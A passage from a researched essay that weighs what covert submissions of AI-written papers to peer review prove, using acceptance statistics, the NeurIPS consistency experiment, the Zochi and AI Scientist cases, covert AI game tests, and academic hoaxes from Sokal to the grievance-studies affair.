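The same gap divided the three hoaxers. According to Areo's account, only Lindsay had dealt with the journals. But only Boghossian had a university post, as Flier notes, so he alone faced discipline for the contact with editors. René Mayrhofer, who signed the complaint about the Linux patches, defended this kind of difference in a comment on LWN. He argued that democratic countries hold publicly funded research to a higher standard than private business, and that academics can't be left to decide for themselves whether their experiments on people are ethical.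 This explains why universities have ethics boards, but it gives reviewers no reason to mind less when a company deceives them, and a company usually has more to gain from a favourable result.

Conferences can close part of the gap, because their rules apply to everyone who submits. After the Linux dispute, IEEE S&P set up an ethics committee that can reject a paper whatever its technical merit, even if a university board has approved the research. The organisers noted that some authors have no board and that boards often don't understand the risks of computer-security research. But such a committee can review only what is in the paper. It could have examined the deception in the Minnesota paper, which described it, but an AI-made paper about training neural networks would not mention that its submission was an experiment. Only a rule that requires authors to disclose AI use, and penalises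 those who don't, would cover a company that announces its result in a blog post.

For federally funded research, the government could settle who counts as a subject, because the Common Rule gives the head of the relevant department or agency the final say on whether the rule covers an activity. HHS could issue guidance on whether a review is information about the reviewer, and whether the answer changes when the researcher is studying the reviewer's mistakes. A board's published decision on a complete plan for a fully covert test would also help by showing how a board applies the waiver in practice.

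Neither would show a board how much reviewers mind. Conferences could find out by asking them, before any test, whether they would object to reading an AI-made paper without being told, and whether their answer would change if a company used the review in its advertising. If nearly all of them said they wouldn't mind, a board could waive consent with some confidence. If a third said they would refuse, it would be hard to argue that a waiver would not harm reviewers' rights and welfare.

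## What an acceptance shows about the AI

An ethics board has to weigh the risks of a covert demonstration against the knowledge it will produce. One accepted paper is rather weak evidence of what an AI can do, because luck plays a large part in peer review and demonstrators choose both what to submit and which results to announce.

### One acceptance in three

One of The AI Scientist's three papers scored above the acceptance threshold at an ICLR 2025 workshop. That is a success rate of 33%, but the exact 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from about 1% to 91%. If the true rate were 0.8%, the chance of at least one success in three papers would be only 2.5%, and if it were 91%, the chance of one success or none would be about the same.

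If three papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, the workshop's acceptance rate, exactly one would be accepted 19% of the time. If each had a 10% chance, exactly one would be accepted 24% of the time. So a system as good as the workshop's typical authors is about as likely to get this result as a much weaker one.

A bigger test would narrow the interval. If a venue accepted 12 of 40 papers, the interval would run from 17% to 47%. But reviewing 40 papers at 8 to 16 hours each would take 320 to 640 hours, so a test kept small to spare reviewers is also less informative.

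### Failures that nobody announces

These intervals apply only when readers know how many papers the demonstrator sent. If readers hear only about successes, even a weak system can look capable. The table shows the chance of at least one acceptance.

| Papers sent | If each has a 5% chance | If each has a 10% chance | If each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
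| 10 | 40% | 65% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99% |

Suppose a reader wants to know whether each of an AI system's papers has a 10% or a 50% chance of being accepted. If the company submitted one paper and a conference accepted it, that result is five times as likely with a 50% chance as with a 10% chance. If the company submitted 20 papers and would have announced any success, a system with a 50% chance per paper would almost certainly have produced at least one acceptance, but a system with a 10% chance would have done so 88% of the time. The announcement is then only 1.14 times as likely to come from the better system, so it gives the reader almost no evidence about which system the company has.

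This can happen without any single company hiding anything. If 20 start-ups each submit one paper with a 10% chance of acceptance, and those rejected say nothing, the public will probably read about a success and never learn of the 18 or so failures. Someone reading one announcement therefore also needs to know about other companies' attempts, which is an argument for a public register of such tests.

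### How often two committees agree

Even with an honest count of attempts, an acceptance doesn't settle how good a paper is, because reviewers often disagree. The best measurement of this disagreement comes from NeurIPS 2021, where the programme chairs chose 10% of submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) analysed the 882 of these papers still under review when the first reviews came out, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

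The committees didn't know about the duplicates. The authors found out just before they received two sets of reviews and had to keep the experiment secret. An ethics board approved the plan without requiring explicit consent, but asked the chairs to say in the call for papers that they would run experiments. The experiment added about 10% to the programme committee's workload.

The two committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 papers, or 23.0%. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35.1%. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. A 2014 NeurIPS experiment found a similar disagreement rate of 25.9% on 166 papers, so the conference's growth doesn't seem to have made its decisions more random. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in ICLR's decisions from 2017 to 2025 by simulating pairs of committees.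 When its simulation most closely followed the NeurIPS set-up, the disagreement rate for 2021 agreed with the 23.0% observed at NeurIPS.

Much of the disagreement was mild. The chairs surveyed senior committee members about the disputed papers, and 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. For 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

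### From acceptance to quality

The NeurIPS results make it possible to estimate how much an acceptance should change someone's opinion of a paper. Yamada and colleagues left out the papers that authors had withdrawn, which gives these counts:

| | Other committee accepts | Other committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reference committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| Reference committee rejects | 96 | 462 |

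If the reference committee's decisions were correct, the other committee wrongly rejected 107 of 206 good papers, a false-negative rate of 0.52, and wrongly accepted 96 of 558 bad ones, a false-positive rate of 0.17. A good paper therefore had a 48% chance of acceptance, and a bad one 17%, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that a paper is good by about 2.8 (48/17).

What that means depends on how often the AI writes good papers in the first place.

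| Share of the AI's papers that are good | Chance that a paper is good after one acceptance | After one rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 3% |
| 10% | 24% | 7% |
| 25% | 48% | 17% |
| 50% | 74% | 39% |

Someone who thought one in ten of a system's papers was good should still think an accepted paper is probably not good, while someone who already rated the system highly should be fairly confident that it is. People who disagree about what an acceptance proves may have started with different opinions of the AI.

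The figure of 2.8 is rough, and would rise to 3.4 if the 118 withdrawn papers were counted as rejected by both committees. More seriously, the reference committee was no more reliable than the other one, so "good" here only means that a particular group of reviewers liked the paper. Suppose instead that 26% of the papers really were good, about the share each committee accepted, and that the committees made independent mistakes at the same rates. The same counts then imply that each committee accepted about 68% of good papers and 12% of the others. An acceptance would multiply the odds that a paper was good by nearly six.

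But committees probably don't make independent mistakes, especially about AI-made papers. Two groups of reviewers can both fall for fluent writing, and neither would notice invented data that can be detected only from the logs. *ScientistOne* (2026), which presents a competing research system, reports the scores that an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer gave to 15 papers by the second version of The AI Scientist. The papers averaged 3.1 out of 4 for clarity but only 1.5 for soundness. This is weak evidence, because the reviewer was an AI and the comparison came from a competitor. But if the scores are right, the system writes much better than it experiments, so its papers could mislead two committees in the same way.

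Reviewers also miss things that anyone could check. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers at language-processing conferences that cited at least one work that does not exist, a typical mistake of AI writing tools. More than 100 of them were accepted at one conference, EMNLP 2025. One false reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, but these cases show that acceptance doesn't guarantee anyone looked up the sources. Where a direct check is possible, such as verifying a mathematical proof by computer, it is much better evidence than a committee's approval.

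The acceptance rate also limits what an acceptance can show. If a workshop accepts 70% of submissions, learning that a typical submission was accepted can make it at most 1.4 times (1 / 0.7) as likely to be good, however well the reviewers judge. At a conference that accepts 20%, the limit is five times.

### How much the AI did

Nobody edited The AI Scientist's three papers, but its developers chose which ones the reviewers saw. Yamada and colleagues report how many options the team had at each stage before keeping one.

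| Subject of the paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training penalty (the paper above the threshold) | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Wrong labels in training data | The same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The total is 161 ideas, although the team mentioned only about forty in its earlier account. For the pest paper, people also chose real-world datasets and changed the prompt to steer the system towards fields such as agriculture and public health.

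The team checked that ideas suited the workshop, that the code ran and tested the stated hypothesis, and that drafts had no missing figures or broken citations. The team argues that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with many worse ones at greater total cost. That is a good answer if the claim is only that the AI can write such a paper, but it doesn't show how often the AI does so. The one paper above the threshold came from 37 drafts across the three projects, or about 3%. Some of the unsubmitted drafts might also have passed, so 3% is roughly a minimum.

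Choosing among drafts can improve the result a lot. If the team had reliably picked the best of the 24 drafts for the highest-scoring paper, that draft would on average have been better than 96% of the drafts the system would write from the same experiment, though the team probably chose less well than that. *ScientistOne* reports a smaller effect. ScholarPeer gave papers by the second version of The AI Scientist an average score of 2.5 out of 10, which rose to 3.4 when only the best of three attempts at each task was counted. For another system, AI-Researcher, the average rose from 3.4 to 4.0.

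When people choose which of an AI's outputs to submit, reviewers are partly scoring those people's judgement. The selection would matter less if the AI did it, because a system that writes 24 drafts and submits the best one without help has shown that it can judge its own work, which is a useful research skill.

Yamada and colleagues also found that their own automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers produced with newer models, so a test from early 2025 is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

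### Zochi at ACL 2025

In the strongest single result from 2025, ACL, the leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by Intology's Zochi for its main programme. According to ACL (2025), the conference received more than 8,300 submissions that year and accepted 1,700, about 20%, for the main conference and another 1,392 for Findings, a companion publication. Intology reported that the senior reviewer who summarised the reviews gave Zochi's paper a score of 4, which put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

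Zochi's ACL acceptance is much better evidence than a workshop acceptance, but it is one success in one attempt, so the exact 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Intology said it had submitted only one paper, which suggests there were no hidden rejections at ACL. But reviewers for an ICLR workshop had already accepted a preliminary version, and Zochi then improved the method and ran more experiments. Human researchers develop papers this way too, but it makes the ACL paper a poor guide to what Zochi would usually produce from scratch.

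The high score is less decisive than it looks, because review scores are noisy. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' final average scores was 0.586, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If ACL's scores are equally noisy and roughly follow a bell curve, a paper on the edge of the top 8.2% would on average land around the 79th percentile with a second set of reviewers, close to the cut-off for acceptance. A paper well inside the top group would do better. The NeurIPS committees agreed least about the very top papers. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

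Intology called Zochi the first AI system to "independently pass peer review" at a conference of this rank. But by the company's own account, its staff chose the general research area, checked the work, made the figures, formatted citations, fixed minor errors and answered the reviewers.

The figures and formatting are minor, and a responsible company should do the checking. The replies matter more, because they let authors correct misunderstandings before the decision. In the NeurIPS experiment, some authors wrote a full reply only for the copy of their paper with better scores, and 22.7% of the duplicated papers were accepted, against 25.8% of the rest. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that this neglect may explain the gap, though they can't be sure.

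It is fairer to say that Zochi did most of the research and its developers got the paper through review, which is still impressive for 2025. Yamada and colleagues, who were comparing rival systems with their own, make a similar distinction about the earlier workshop papers. They note that people steered Zochi's experiments and wrote the related-work sections of Carl's papers.

### Contests with many scored rounds

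Secretly entering an AI in games can give far better evidence of its ability, because each game ends with a score and the AI can play dozens. The systems in two well-known past cases are old by current standards.

From 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017, a player first called Magister and then Master won 60 online games of Go against leading professionals and lost none. It was a new version of AlphaGo, the Go program built by Google's DeepMind. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* describes it as a mystery player that beat opponents including Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

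The program won all 60 games, which gives an exact 95% interval of 94% to 100% for its chance of winning. The same interval for The AI Scientist's chance of acceptance is 1% to 91%. The games were public, so DeepMind couldn't leave out losses under that name. Opponents also had a reason to try hard, since the professional Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan to the first person to beat the program.

Many of the players suspected that Master was a machine because it played about ten games a day with hardly any rest. Ke Jie reportedly knew beforehand that it was AlphaGo, but still lost all three of his games. DeepMind's operator revealed his identity before the last game.

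The speed of the games was an important limit on Master's record. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, called them "unofficial online games at fast time controls", according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017). Nearly all gave players 20 or 30 seconds a move, which probably hurts a person more than a computer. DeepMind dealt with that objection in May 2017, when the same version beat Ke Jie 3–0 in an announced match at a much slower pace. So secrecy wasn't needed to show that AlphaGo was the stronger player.

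Secrecy mattered more for Cicero, an AI Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe, negotiating privately and making promises they may break. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero entered an online league anonymously and played 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It faced 82 human opponents, by Meta's count, and sent 5,277 messages. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

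The website told its users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI players, but it did not tell Cicero's opponents that there was one in their game. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the team wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and expected people to treat a known AI differently. In earlier experiments without conversation, several players said they had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it. Afterwards the team told every participant about the AI, asked for consent before publishing anyone's conversations and offered a way to contact the researchers.

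The case for secrecy is much stronger here than it was for Master, because Diplomacy players who know that an opponent is a machine can refuse to ally with it, which changes the game being measured. A Go player who knows still faces the same moves. The Diplomacy players were also debriefed better than most reviewers of AI-made papers have been.

Games are easier to score than research, and winning at Diplomacy doesn't show that an AI can do anything else. Research demonstrations can still copy the method of setting the number of rounds in advance and publishing every result.

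### AI-made papers in 2026

By 2026 researchers were using AI so heavily that it had become harder to say which papers were an AI's work. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that helped extend a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. The team submitted one paper to ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, which accepted it for a talk in the main programme. But people had thoroughly checked and edited the manuscript, and the team describes it as the work of human researchers who used the system as a tool.

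That description makes the acceptance weak evidence of what the system can do alone, and the team doesn't present it as more. Two companies could do the same work, and one could announce an AI scientist while the other announced productive researchers. Readers can compare the two claims only if each company says what the AI did and what its staff did.

Other developers use AI judges instead of conference reviewers. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of its system's papers. This approach allows large samples and takes none of volunteers' time, but it measures an AI judge's approval rather than a human committee's. ScholarPeer accepted only 65.8% of 38 papers that NeurIPS 2025 had accepted. The scores alone can't show whether the system writes better papers than successful NeurIPS authors or ScholarPeer gives higher scores for something about its papers that a committee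 might not reward. The system also started from those accepted papers, so people had already done some of the work of finding a promising question.

An automated reviewer's decisions can match human ones only loosely. Yamada and colleagues tested the reviewer built for The AI Scientist on ICLR papers from 2025, and it accepted 83% of the papers the conference had accepted, but also 52% of those the conference had rejected. Its acceptance of a paper therefore raised the odds that the conference had accepted it by a factor of only about 1.6. In another test, telling the AI to accept when unsure raised the share of rejected papers it accepted from 45% to 88%. A different automated reviewer could do better, but a high acceptance rate from it means little until its developers have tested it on papers that people rejected.

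### What a convincing report would contain

A demonstrator who wants an acceptance to count as evidence of ability could publish the following:

- **Every attempt.** The report lists each paper and venue, including rejections, withdrawals and organisers who refused, and compares them with a dated plan from before the first submission.
- **The selection.** It gives the number of ideas, experiments and drafts, and explains who chose among them and by what rule. Submitting a random sample of finished papers would show the system's usual quality.
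- **The human work.** It covers the choice of topic and data, corrections during experiments, figures, edits and replies to reviewers.
- **The venue and the verdict.** It names the track, its acceptance rate and every score, and says whether the organisers made a final decision.
- **An independent check.** Outside experts see the code and full logs as well as the paper, and assess comparable human papers in the same way.
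- **The uncertainty.** It gives an interval for the success rate and names the models used, so that readers don't apply an old result to a newer system.

The AI Scientist's team published much of this, including its two failures and the number of drafts it passed over. Intology gave the score, the number of ACL submissions and a fairly frank account of the human help, but didn't say in its announcement how many other ideas or drafts Zochi had produced before staff chose that paper.

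## What academic hoaxes showed about the journals they fooled

Academic hoaxers use an acceptance to show that a journal is bad, whereas companies that announce an AI's accepted paper mostly want to show that the AI is good. Hoaxers have done this for more than forty years, so critics have had time to work out how much an acceptance proves. A useful way to assess a hoax is to treat it as an experiment and ask what the hoaxer sent and where, how often editors accepted it, and what that rate can be compared with.

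### Published papers under unknown names

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, described a hoax that used real research. They took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American departments, one from each of 12 well-regarded psychology journals. They replaced the authors' names and universities with invented names and institutions, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. The journals rejected about 80% of the submissions, and their referees could see the invented names.

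Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article. Nine of the 12 articles therefore went through review as new work, and the journals rejected eight of them. Sixteen of the 18 referees recommended rejection, and many complained of "serious methodological flaws".

Unlike most hoaxes, Peters and Ceci's allows a comparison, because each journal had already accepted the same research. The earlier acceptances make it hard to argue that the articles were below the journals' standards, but they don't explain why the journals reached a different verdict the second time. Peters and Ceci discussed several explanations, but many readers took the result as proof that referees look down on unknown institutions.

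Chance could also explain many of the rejections. If the journals had accepted papers at random, with a 20% chance for each, they would have accepted at most one of the nine articles 44% of the time. If they had been as consistent as the two NeurIPS 2021 committees, which each accepted about half of the papers the other accepted, this would have happened only 2% of the time. So either these journals' decisions were much more random than those of NeurIPS, or something else, perhaps the names, counted against the articles. Peters and Ceci could have tested these two explanations by giving half of the articles invented authors at famous universities. Their fake institutions also had rather odd names, and a referee might reasonably be slower to trust data from a Center for Human Potential than from an obscure college.

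In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, Armstrong (1982) jokingly replied that Peters and Ceci were obviously ignorant of the "author's formula", a set of rules for getting published that he had drawn from research on journals. The rules included avoiding important problems, surprising results and clear writing. Later hoaxers took that kind of advice seriously and wrote what they thought each journal would accept.

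### Two acceptances without referees

Alan Sokal's 1996 hoax article in *Social Text* argued that physical reality is a social and linguistic construct and that quantum gravity has progressive political implications. In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal called the hoax a "modest (though admittedly uncontrolled) experiment" to find out whether a leading cultural-studies journal would publish nonsense that sounded good and flattered the editors' beliefs. He sent one article to one journal, which published it, and he concluded that some fashionable parts of the American academic left had become intellectually lazy.

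*Social Text* did not use peer review, so its acceptance of the article doesn't show how referees in cultural studies behave. Andrew Ross, one of its editors, wrote in 1996 that the editors had hesitated over the article but took it for the offbeat contribution of a progressive physicist. He also said that they regretted publishing it. His co-editor Bruce Robbins recalled thirty years later in *Belittled Magazine* that only four people had read it for the journal, and that all four approved.

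The sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz (2020) thinks that Sokal's hoax mainly demonstrated the prestige of a physics professor. He points out that the editors wanted a respected physicist for a special issue on the "science wars", a dispute about how far social forces shape science. They had asked Sokal for changes, which he refused to make. Sokal could have tested Lagerspetz's explanation by sending the same text to a similar journal under the name of an unknown literary scholar.

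Prestige doesn't fully excuse the editors. In a letter printed in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel accepted that a referee has to trust an author's report of an experiment. But Sokal reported no experiment, and his mistakes were visible on the page. One passage connected the axiom of choice, a rule about sets in mathematics, with being "pro-choice" on abortion. A mathematician would have spotted that quickly, but the editors didn't ask one. Steve Fuller, who had an essay in the same issue as Sokal's paper, admitted in another letter that he hadn't recognized the hoax either and had taken Sokal for a physicist who was too impressed by cultural studies.

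Sokal later narrowed his claim, saying that publication proved only that the editors of one rather marginal journal had neglected their duty. That seems right, although he had called the journal a leading one when he announced the hoax.

The best-known computer-science hoax also succeeded without any referee approving the paper. In 2005 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen, a program that fills sentence templates with computing jargon and adds fake graphs and references. They sent two of its papers to WMSCI, a large conference known for emailing researchers to ask for submissions. The organisers rejected one and accepted the other as a "non-reviewed" paper, because they had received no referee comments on it. When the students revealed the hoax, the organisers withdrew the acceptance. The students wanted to show that the conference had low standards, and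 its policy of accepting papers that nobody has reviewed is fairly good evidence of that.

Other people then used SCIgen without revealing it. Cyril Labbé, a French computer scientist, built software that recognised SCIgen's vocabulary, and in 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 of the papers he had found in conference proceedings. By 2021 he and Guillaume Cabanac had counted 243 papers containing SCIgen text, of which publishers had retracted or removed only 46.

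The published SCIgen papers are stronger evidence than the students' hoax because they appeared at many venues and nobody can claim they had hidden merit. Still, no one knows how many others conferences rejected, and Cabanac and Labbé estimated that only about 75 of every million computing papers were of this kind. Some venues were clearly publishing papers that nobody had read, but the estimate isn't evidence that most were.

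### Bohannon's 304 journals

In a much larger sting in 2013, John Bohannon sent 304 open-access journals a fake cancer paper whose main graph contradicted its conclusion. Open-access journals let anyone read their articles for free, and many charge the authors instead, which gives a dishonest publisher a reason to accept everything. Columbia Journalism Review's *Openly accessible* (2013) called the sting by far the most ambitious attempt to check peer review in open-access publishing.

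By the time Science printed the results, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, according to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). Another 29 seemed to be defunct, and 20 were still considering it. Of the 255 journals that reached a decision, 62% accepted the paper, with a sampling error of about six percentage points. Sokal's hoax was accepted by a single journal, which isn't enough to estimate an acceptance rate.

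Only 36 journals sent reviewers' comments that identified the paper's glaring flaws, and 16 of those accepted it anyway, as infoDOCKET's *Scholarly Publishing* (2013) notes. The editors at these 16 journals ignored sound reviews, but a hoaxer who counts only acceptances would blame the reviewers. PLOS ONE, probably the best-known journal in the sample, rejected the paper and was the only one to raise its possible ethical problems.

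Bohannon sent nothing to journals that charge readers for subscriptions. In *The Science Peer Review Sting*, the open-access advocate Stevan Harnad objected that Bohannon needed to include them to show that low standards are specific to open access, perhaps matching the journals for field, age and impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles). Harnad thought the open-access journals would probably still have accepted more often, but the sting doesn't provide the evidence to tell whether he is right. *Science* also had a stake in the answer because it sells subscriptions.

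The design does support one comparison, between two groups of journals. Bohannon drew 167 from the Directory of Open Access Journals, which was meant to list legitimate ones, 121 from librarian Jeffrey Beall's list of suspected "predatory" publishers, and 16 that were on both. He reported in Science that, among journals that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, against 45% of those in the directory. Since both groups received essentially the same paper, this is good evidence that Beall's suspicions were often justified and that the directory wasn't checking journals carefully enough.

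### Counting the grievance-studies papers

The grievance-studies hoaxers Peter Boghossian and James Lindsay made a flawed first attempt in May 2017, when they published a paper arguing that the penis, as a concept, causes climate change. A gender-studies journal had rejected it, according to Lagerspetz, and it ended up in a pay-to-publish journal with no direct connection to the field. Boghossian and Lindsay later conceded that much of the criticism was legitimate and that the paper couldn't prove much about gender studies.

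Helen Pluckrose then joined them for a bigger project, which they described in *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo, 2018). They planned to send papers almost only to ranked, peer-reviewed journals, pay no fees, and admit the hoax if an editor or reviewer asked. They wrote 20 papers in ten months and reported that seven were accepted, seven were still in progress and six had failed. One accepted paper claimed to find "rape culture" among dogs in Portland parks, and another adapted part of a chapter of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* to feminist theory. A third, a rambling poetic monologue, was partly written by an online teenage poetry generator, and the Journal of Poetry Therapy accepted it without asking for changes.

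Lagerspetz reconstructed the project from the reviews and letters that the hoaxers published. He counted 19 manuscripts, 28 submissions and 21 final decisions, so the success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt.

| What counts as an attempt | Attempts | Acceptances | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts that went to peer review | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Papers written, by the hoaxers' count | 20 | 7 | 35% |
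| Final decisions by journals | 21 | 7 | 33% |
| Submissions recorded on the project's website | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| Submissions Lindsay mentioned on Twitter | 48 | 7 | 15% |

Lindsay's figure of 48 seems to include early attempts that aren't listed on the website. The hoaxers said that 80% of their papers went to full peer review, which is hard to reconcile with Lagerspetz's 11 out of 19. None of these rates means much alone, because nobody knows how often the same journals accept sincere papers from newcomers.

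Lagerspetz found that the journals that accepted a paper had an average impact factor of 0.891, compared with 1.583 for those that rejected one. The hoaxers had aimed for the top journals in each field but had more success with lower-ranked ones. He also found that papers reporting invented data were the easiest to get accepted. The dog-park paper described nearly 1,000 hours of observation that never took place. When reviewers asked how the author had collected the data, the hoaxers made up more detail. The reviewers were right to ask, but a reviewer has no practical way to discover that the answer is a lie.

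The reviewers also helped the hoaxers improve their papers. Eleven manuscripts received 37 reviews, averaging 1,037 words, with 97 suggestions for further reading. At two to four hours each, the reviews took 74 to 148 hours of the reviewers' time. The hoaxers followed the advice until their work no longer looked amateurish. Lagerspetz concludes that the project mostly tested whether three people trained in mathematics, philosophy and history could learn to write convincingly in a neighbouring field.

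His account is not neutral either. He suggests looking for the project's undisclosed funders in a conservative political movement, but his only grounds are the hoaxers' silence about their funding and the movement's hostility to gender studies. His counts don't depend on this suspicion and come from documents the hoaxers released.

### What the hoaxers say about the missing control group

The main criticism of the "grievance studies" hoax is that the hoaxers targeted only fields they disliked, so there is no way to know whether the problem is specific to those fields (Times Higher Education, *What the ‘grievance studies’ hoax is really about*). al-Gharbi (2018), in *Sokal Squared Grievance Studies Hoax*, adds that earlier studies with falsely attributed papers mostly had control groups and larger samples. William Epstein's two versions of a social-work study are one example.

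In 2002 physicists argued publicly over whether papers by the French twins Igor and Grichka Bogdanov made any sense. Respected physics journals had published the papers, and the twins insisted that their work was sincere. If a hoaxer had written the same papers to expose physics, the hoax would have looked like a great success.

Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian concede that their study was not "particularly controlled". They call it a reflexive ethnography, an attempt to understand an academic culture by joining it, and they consider the reviewers' comments more revealing than the acceptances. This is a reasonable defence of part of their evidence. One reviewer of a paper on "fat bodybuilding" agreed with its central claim but objected to the phrase "final frontier" because it implied colonial expansion, which is some evidence of the reviewer's priorities. But the hoaxers published selected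 comments, and readers would need to compare them with comments from reviewers in other fields to tell how unusual they are.

The hoaxers also deserve credit for reporting a result that went against them. They had expected good gender-studies journals to publish obvious hoaxes, but by November 2017 they had decided they were wrong. People who cite the affair as proof that these journals will print any gibberish are repeating the claim the hoaxers gave up. The later papers succeeded because the hoaxers had studied the literature and used it to support absurd conclusions.

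In Areo, Pluckrose and Lindsay responded to Portland State's ruling by arguing that nobody can audit journals after warning them. This doesn't answer the complaint about the lack of a control group, because the hoaxers could have sent papers to economics or psychology journals just as secretly.

They ask readers not to infer that academia as a whole is corrupt, and say that in most fields peer review "works extremely well". Their conclusions depend on that contrast, but they tested no other field, so they only assumed that peer review works better elsewhere. They also estimate that 10 to 12 papers would have been accepted if journalists hadn't exposed the hoax early, but even 12 acceptances wouldn't show how journals in other fields would have responded.

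### A ChatGPT paper with the reveal inside

One of the first AI-era papers in this tradition was much gentler. In *Chatting and cheating*, Cotton, Cotton and Shipway (2023) discussed what ChatGPT meant for cheating at universities. Near the end, they revealed that ChatGPT had written everything up to that point except the subheadings and references. The journal *Innovations in Education and Teaching International* published the paper on 13 March 2023, a week after accepting it.

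Wu reports in *Professors publish AI-generated paper that fools reviewers* that the three academics told the editors about their plan and got permission before submitting. The three reviewers apparently had no warning, but the manuscript itself revealed ChatGPT's role. According to the academics, the reviewers said in their feedback that they had believed a person was the author until they reached that part. The reviewers therefore read most of the paper without knowing about ChatGPT, but they knew by the time they gave their verdicts.

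The headline that the paper "fools reviewers" is therefore only half right. The reviewers mistook ChatGPT's prose for a person's, which is some evidence that it read like ordinary academic writing, but the surprise ending corrected them before they recommended the paper. The ending was also the paper's best argument, and the same text without it might have failed. The University of Plymouth, where two of the paper's three writers worked, says the three also inserted genuine references throughout. That removed an obvious clue, since ChatGPT often invented references at the time.

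The paper is weak evidence about ability or vigilance, but its format solves two ethical problems. Every reviewer learned the truth directly and could consider it before making a recommendation. An editor could improve on this by withholding the last page, which contains the disclosure, until each reviewer had submitted a provisional score. Reviewers could then read the page and change their scores, giving the test both a blind and an informed verdict from each reviewer.

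### Work the author thinks is bad

A hoax counts against a journal only if the paper is bad. Hoaxers usually assume this because they wrote the paper to be bad, but an author's opinion doesn't prove that it is. In *Sokal's Hoax*, the physicist Steven Weinberg, who sympathised with Sokal, imagined a union economist submitting arguments against a higher minimum wage to a conservative magazine. Weinberg wrote that the arguments could be good even if the economist thought them false.

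Geoff Cole, a psychologist, read the hoaxers' paper on fat bodybuilding and came to agree with many of the field's arguments. He published a critique of the hoaxers' method, they responded, and he answered them in *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time*. His reaction shows that calling a thesis "ludicrous" is an opinion that a competent reader can reject, though it doesn't show that the paper was sound. Bohannon's flaw, a graph that contradicts the paper's own conclusion, is a much better test because it isn't a matter of opinion.

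People who submit AI work to demonstrate a system are often in the opposite position to hoaxers. Intology thought that Zochi's paper was good. If the company was right, ACL's reviewers did their job by accepting it, and the acceptance is evidence of the AI's ability, not of a flaw in the conference's reviewing. A company can't use one acceptance to prove both that its system does excellent research and that peer review accepts bad papers. The distinction was clear with SCIgen, because nobody took the acceptance of its paper as a sign that the program could do computer science.

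A demonstration can still test reviewers' vigilance if the team records each paper's flaws before submitting it. The AI Scientist's developers rated their crop-pest paper 3 out of 10, while one workshop reviewer gave it 7. Such a gap would be informative if the low rating were recorded before submission, preferably by outside experts. Without a record, the team can wait for the decision and then claim that the paper was good if it was accepted, or that it was a test of the reviewers if it was rejected.

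Hidden failures, easy venues and invented data can distort an AI demonstration just as they distort a hoax. But large conferences publish their acceptance rates, so AI demonstrators can make at least a rough comparison with human authors, while the grievance-studies hoaxers had no equivalent figures.

### A test that could compare two fields

To find out whether one field's journals are worse than another's, an experimenter needs to send both sound and flawed papers to journals in each field. The invented figures in the table show why.

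| | Accepts the sound version | Accepts the flawed version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Field B | 45% | 40% | 5 points |

Field A's reviewers can usually tell flawed papers from sound ones, while field B's reviewers barely can. A hoaxer who sent only flawed papers would miss this difference and find the two fields equally bad.

The sound and flawed versions of a paper should be identical except for the flaw, and experts from each field should agree beforehand that the flaw is serious. Otherwise the result would only reflect the hoaxer's opinion of the field. The experimenter should assign versions to journals at random, use equally plausible author names, count only the first decision and publish every result. Michael Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* used a similar method in 1977. He gave 75 reviewers manuscripts with the same procedures but different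 results, and found that they were much harsher on manuscripts whose results contradicted their own views.

In 2022 Jürgen Huber and colleagues used the same method to address the question that Peters and Ceci left open. They sent reviewers a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher, and varied which name the reviewers saw. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw only the little-known researcher's name.

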